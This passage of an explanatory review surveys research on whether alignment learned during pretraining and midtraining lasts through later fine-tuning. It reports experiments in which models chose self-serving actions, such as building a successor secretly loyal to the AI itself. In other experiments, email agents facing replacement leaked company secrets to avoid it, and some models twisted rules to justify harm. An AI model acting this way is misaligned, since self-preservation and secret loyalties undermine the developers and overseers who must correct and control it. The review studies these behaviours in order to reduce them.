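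One model was trained on ordinary data, and another on data with most text about AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus about 1% invented documents, including news articles, lectures and film plots, in which an AI system faces a difficult choice. The AI behaves well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the system's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, which put the system's own power or survival ahead of what people wanted. All four models had the same post-training, which was about two million example conversations followed by DPO.

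| Text about AI in pretraining | Before post-training | After post-training | After, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 13% | 9% |

The invented documents covered the same scenarios as these questions. But before post-training, the documents about good behaviour also reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6% on 1,503 textbook questions that had no matching documents, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. The documents' effect lasted less well on personality tests for traits such as narcissism, where post-training removed most of it.

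The documents about bad behaviour are harder to reconcile with Ribot's law, because their influence lasted when they were added late in training but not when they were added early. The model that had seen them throughout pretraining ended up better behaved than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned a lot about bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. When they added such documents only during midtraining, however, the model still chose the misaligned action 45% of the time after post-training.

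Good behaviour did not depend on early training either. With those documents added only in the last 1% of base training, mixed half and half with general data, the model made misaligned choices 15% of the time after post-training, compared with 13% when the documents were included throughout. Adding them only during midtraining resulted in a rate of 24%. Both late versions used about a tenth as many document tokens as the version that included them throughout.

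Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned the finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. All the models continued to behave much as they had after post-training, although earlier research had suggested that models tend to revert to their pretraining behaviour after such fine-tuning. This is encouraging, but the ordinary model held steady too, so the result does not show that pretraining made good behaviour especially durable. The test was also mild, because the models had already seen the multiple-choice questions and the programming data came from the same collection as their post-training data.

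In a harsher test, all four models gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on dangerous medical, risky financial or reckless sports advice, and no kind of pretraining data consistently protected them. An early good influence therefore survived identical post-training and some further practice, but not training that pushed the model towards a bad character.

### Larger models and reasoning training

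In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tried the same documents on a more capable model, about the size of o4-mini. One version trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI systems, one trained on the same amount about badly behaved systems, and one skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning. The researchers left out safety training so it would not hide the effect of the documents.

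The documents still affected answers to Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions in the expected direction, but the effect was smaller, and it was smaller still on the textbook questions. On seven tests of conversation, including one built from real ChatGPT traffic, the two kinds of documents usually led to similar behaviour. There were two exceptions: the model trained on good behaviour did better on a test of whether models avoid blackmailing someone, and the model trained on bad behaviour did better on a test of concern for human well-being. When the models acted as agents, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

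On some conversation tests, the model behaved better after training on either kind of document than it did without that stage. OpenAI suggests the documents may mainly have made questions of good conduct more noticeable to the model, whichever way the stories ended. Scores on most conversation tests also rose during reinforcement learning, even though that training was on mathematics and code. The later training therefore seems to have mattered more than the documents, at least outside the situations the documents described.

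*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic and its fellows, describes training models on documents that discuss a model specification, rather than on fictional stories. A model specification is a developer's description of how its model should behave and why. After this training, the researchers fine-tuned the models on examples of that behaviour.

In a toy experiment, two copies of Llama 3.1 8B were trained on different specifications. Both specifications listed the same cheese preferences, but one attributed them to a liking for affordable things and the other to a liking for American things. Both models then trained on identical conversations in which the assistant preferred, say, cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards the first model favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The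 earlier training determined which value each model learned from the same conversations.

They also tested larger Qwen models as email agents that discover they may soon be replaced and have a chance to prevent it, for instance by leaking company secrets. Training on specification documents before fine-tuning reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, fine-tuning on conversations that included the assistant's reasoning reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. With up to 80,000 such conversations, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents, so the main benefit of the documents for that model may be that it needs fewer examples.

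Explaining the reasons for the rules in a specification also mattered. Models that had learned only a set of rules sometimes twisted them to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases. The rate fell to 12% when the researchers added more detailed rules and to 2% when they instead explained the values behind the original ones.

These results show that midtraining can change what a model learns next. They don't show how long the effect lasts, because Li and colleagues followed midtraining with fine-tuning that supported the same values, whereas a customer's fine-tuning data would usually be unrelated to those values.

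### Compassion that fades under helpfulness training

In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested that case. They took a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on 3,000 invented documents about compassion for animals and fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples of either general helpfulness, from the Dolly dataset, or programming. Another model then judged its answers to questions about animals, for example on whether they took an animal's capacity for pain seriously.

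On 30 questions in English, the midtrained model scored 60.2%. After further training on programming data it scored 65.2%, which was not a significant change. After training on helpfulness data instead, it scored 35.7%. Scores fell most for recognising that animals can suffer, from 83% to 33%, and for admitting uncertainty, from 100% to 50%.

The loss carried over to other languages, although all the fine-tuning was in English. On questions in languages such as Arabic, Thai and Hindi, the midtrained model scored 38.6%, compared with 48.6% after fine-tuning on programming data and 22.9% after fine-tuning on helpfulness data. Seawell and colleagues take this as a sign that midtraining had encoded compassion deeply. If so, deep encoding did not protect it from the helpfulness data. Fine-tuning in English could weaken a value in other languages through the same shared mechanisms that spread it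 to them.

Part of the gap may reflect the quality of the answers more than their values. Training on programming data, which taught the model no ethics, also raised its score on a broader English test of moral reasoning from 58.0% to 71.9%, while training on helpfulness data lowered it to 46.4%. Averaged over English, Malay and Hindi, the two versions scored about the same, partly because the programming version answered in Hindi more often, and both versions wrote worse in Hindi. Dolly's example answers also tend to be short, which leaves less room to consider an animal's interests.

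Reinforcement learning did more damage with only 1,500 prompts. The model's score across all languages fell to 15.4% after training on helpfulness and 30.3% after training on programming. The midtrained model would average about 44% on the same questions, based on its scores by language, so programming did not preserve compassion in this case. The two runs also used different reward models, so the difference between their scores may not be due entirely to what they trained on.

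*Alignment midtraining for animals*, an earlier study by two of the same researchers, compared two ways of teaching a model compassion for animals. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct learned from about 2,500 documents, and another from a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. On an earlier version of the animal test, the copy trained on documents scored 76.8% and the copy trained on questions and answers scored 40.4%. After fine-tuning on 2,500 ordinary instructions, they scored 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000, they scored 52.2% and 51.7%, and the difference was no longer significant.

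The documents had a large advantage at first, but they also supplied 5.12 million tokens of training, compared with 0.19 million for the answers. The gap later disappeared, but the second model's score rose during the ordinary training, so this doesn't show that all the compassion had gone. To measure how much remained, the researchers would have needed a third copy trained on the ordinary instructions but not on compassion.

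### Passing safety from one model to another

Few developers can afford to repeat pretraining to make a model safer. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to transfer the benefits of safer pretraining to other models. Their teacher model was SafeLM, which has 1.7 billion parameters. Its developers had rewritten unsafe web pages as safer text, refusals and moral lessons, then trained the model on the rewritten versions.

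The researchers gave SafeLM and a similar model with standard pretraining the same safety post-training, then fine-tuned both on school mathematics. Harmful compliance rose from 0.2% to 0.8% in SafeLM and from 2.6% to 14.2% in the other model. But SafeLM averaged only 27% on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 48% for the standard model, and on two of them it did little better than guessing. A weak model might keep more of its safety training because it learns little from fine-tuning.

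To pass on its safety, the researchers used on-policy distillation. The standard model, as the student, writes its own answers to prompts from SafeLM's safety data. At each token, training reduces the divergence

D = Σᵥ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)),

where p(v) is the probability the student gives to token v and q(v) is the probability the teacher gives it. D is large when the student favours a token that the teacher almost rules out. If the student gives a harmful word a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.01, that word alone adds about 1.5 to the sum. The student thus gets corrections at the points where it would itself go wrong. Ordinary conversations mixed into the training help it stay useful.

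The table compares students that started from the same standard model. It shows their harmful compliance before and after fine-tuning on mathematics.

| Safety training of the student | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training only | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| Student's own answers, teacher with post-trained safety only | 1.8% | 15.8% |
| SafeLM's answers, SafeLM as teacher | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| Student's own answers, SafeLM as teacher | 0.2% | 5.2% |

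The last student still averaged 48% on the four tests of ability, so its resistance to fine-tuning does not come from being unable to learn. The method also worked on larger models from another family, but less strongly. In Llama-3-8B, the rate of harmful compliance after fine-tuning was 11.9% with the method and 16.7% with safety post-training alone. In a model that also handles images, the rates were 8.8% and 33.3%.

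The students inherited only some of SafeLM's durability. When the researchers replaced a fifth of the mathematics data with harmful examples, the 1.7-billion-parameter student was no safer than one with ordinary safety post-training, while SafeLM stayed much safer than both. They had only one safety-pretrained teacher, so the results may partly depend on how its developers rewrote its data.

### Order, quantity, interleaving and content

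Pretraining comes before post-training, but it also uses more data, mixes many subjects and consists mostly of documents. Any of these other differences could make what a model learns in pretraining last.

The evidence that training lasts longer simply because it comes earlier is weak. *Alignment midtraining for animals* suggests that its effects faded because it taught compassion to a finished assistant, whereas Tice and colleagues started from base models. But the same study trained a base model on documents about compassion, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced that model's compassion too. Dispositions learned later can also last, as in the student models of Shang and colleagues, which had finished pretraining before they learned anything from SafeLM.

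Quantity is a better candidate. Tice and colleagues used at least 500 million tokens of documents, about a hundred times as many as the compassion studies. Beyond a certain amount, though, more may add little. In their experiment, adding documents throughout training took eleven times as many as adding them at the very end, but the results differed by only two percentage points after post-training. Quantity also cannot explain the compute-matched result with music, because every model was trained on the same amount.

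That result is the best evidence for interleaving, but the music that Feng and colleagues mixed into the web text also came earlier. OpenAI trained on the AI documents without mixing in anything else and found little lasting effect on realistic tests. But its model, later training and tests all differed from Tice and colleagues', so the lack of interleaving may not be the reason.

Researchers could separate the effect of order from that of interleaving by training several models on the same documents, placed in a block at the start of pretraining, in a block at the end, or spread throughout. If age protects a disposition, it should last longer when learned from the early block than from the late one. The theory of complementary learning systems instead predicts that the disposition will last longest when the documents are spread out and least when they are in the early block.

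The content of the fine-tuning data made a large difference even when the other factors stayed the same. When Seawell and colleagues fine-tuned the same midtrained model on equal numbers of examples, it lost two-fifths of its compassion score with helpfulness data and none with programming data. The source of the answers also mattered in the distillation experiment, where SafeLM's lessons lasted only when the student trained on its own answers. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that safe answers tend to last better when they resemble what the model would normally write.

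Fine-tuning on code weakened refusal in most of the assistants that Cao and colleagues tested, so it does not preserve every disposition. The hotel's booking data are also more like Dolly's conversations than like code, so a value that survives fine-tuning on code could still fade when the hotel trains its assistant to be more obliging.
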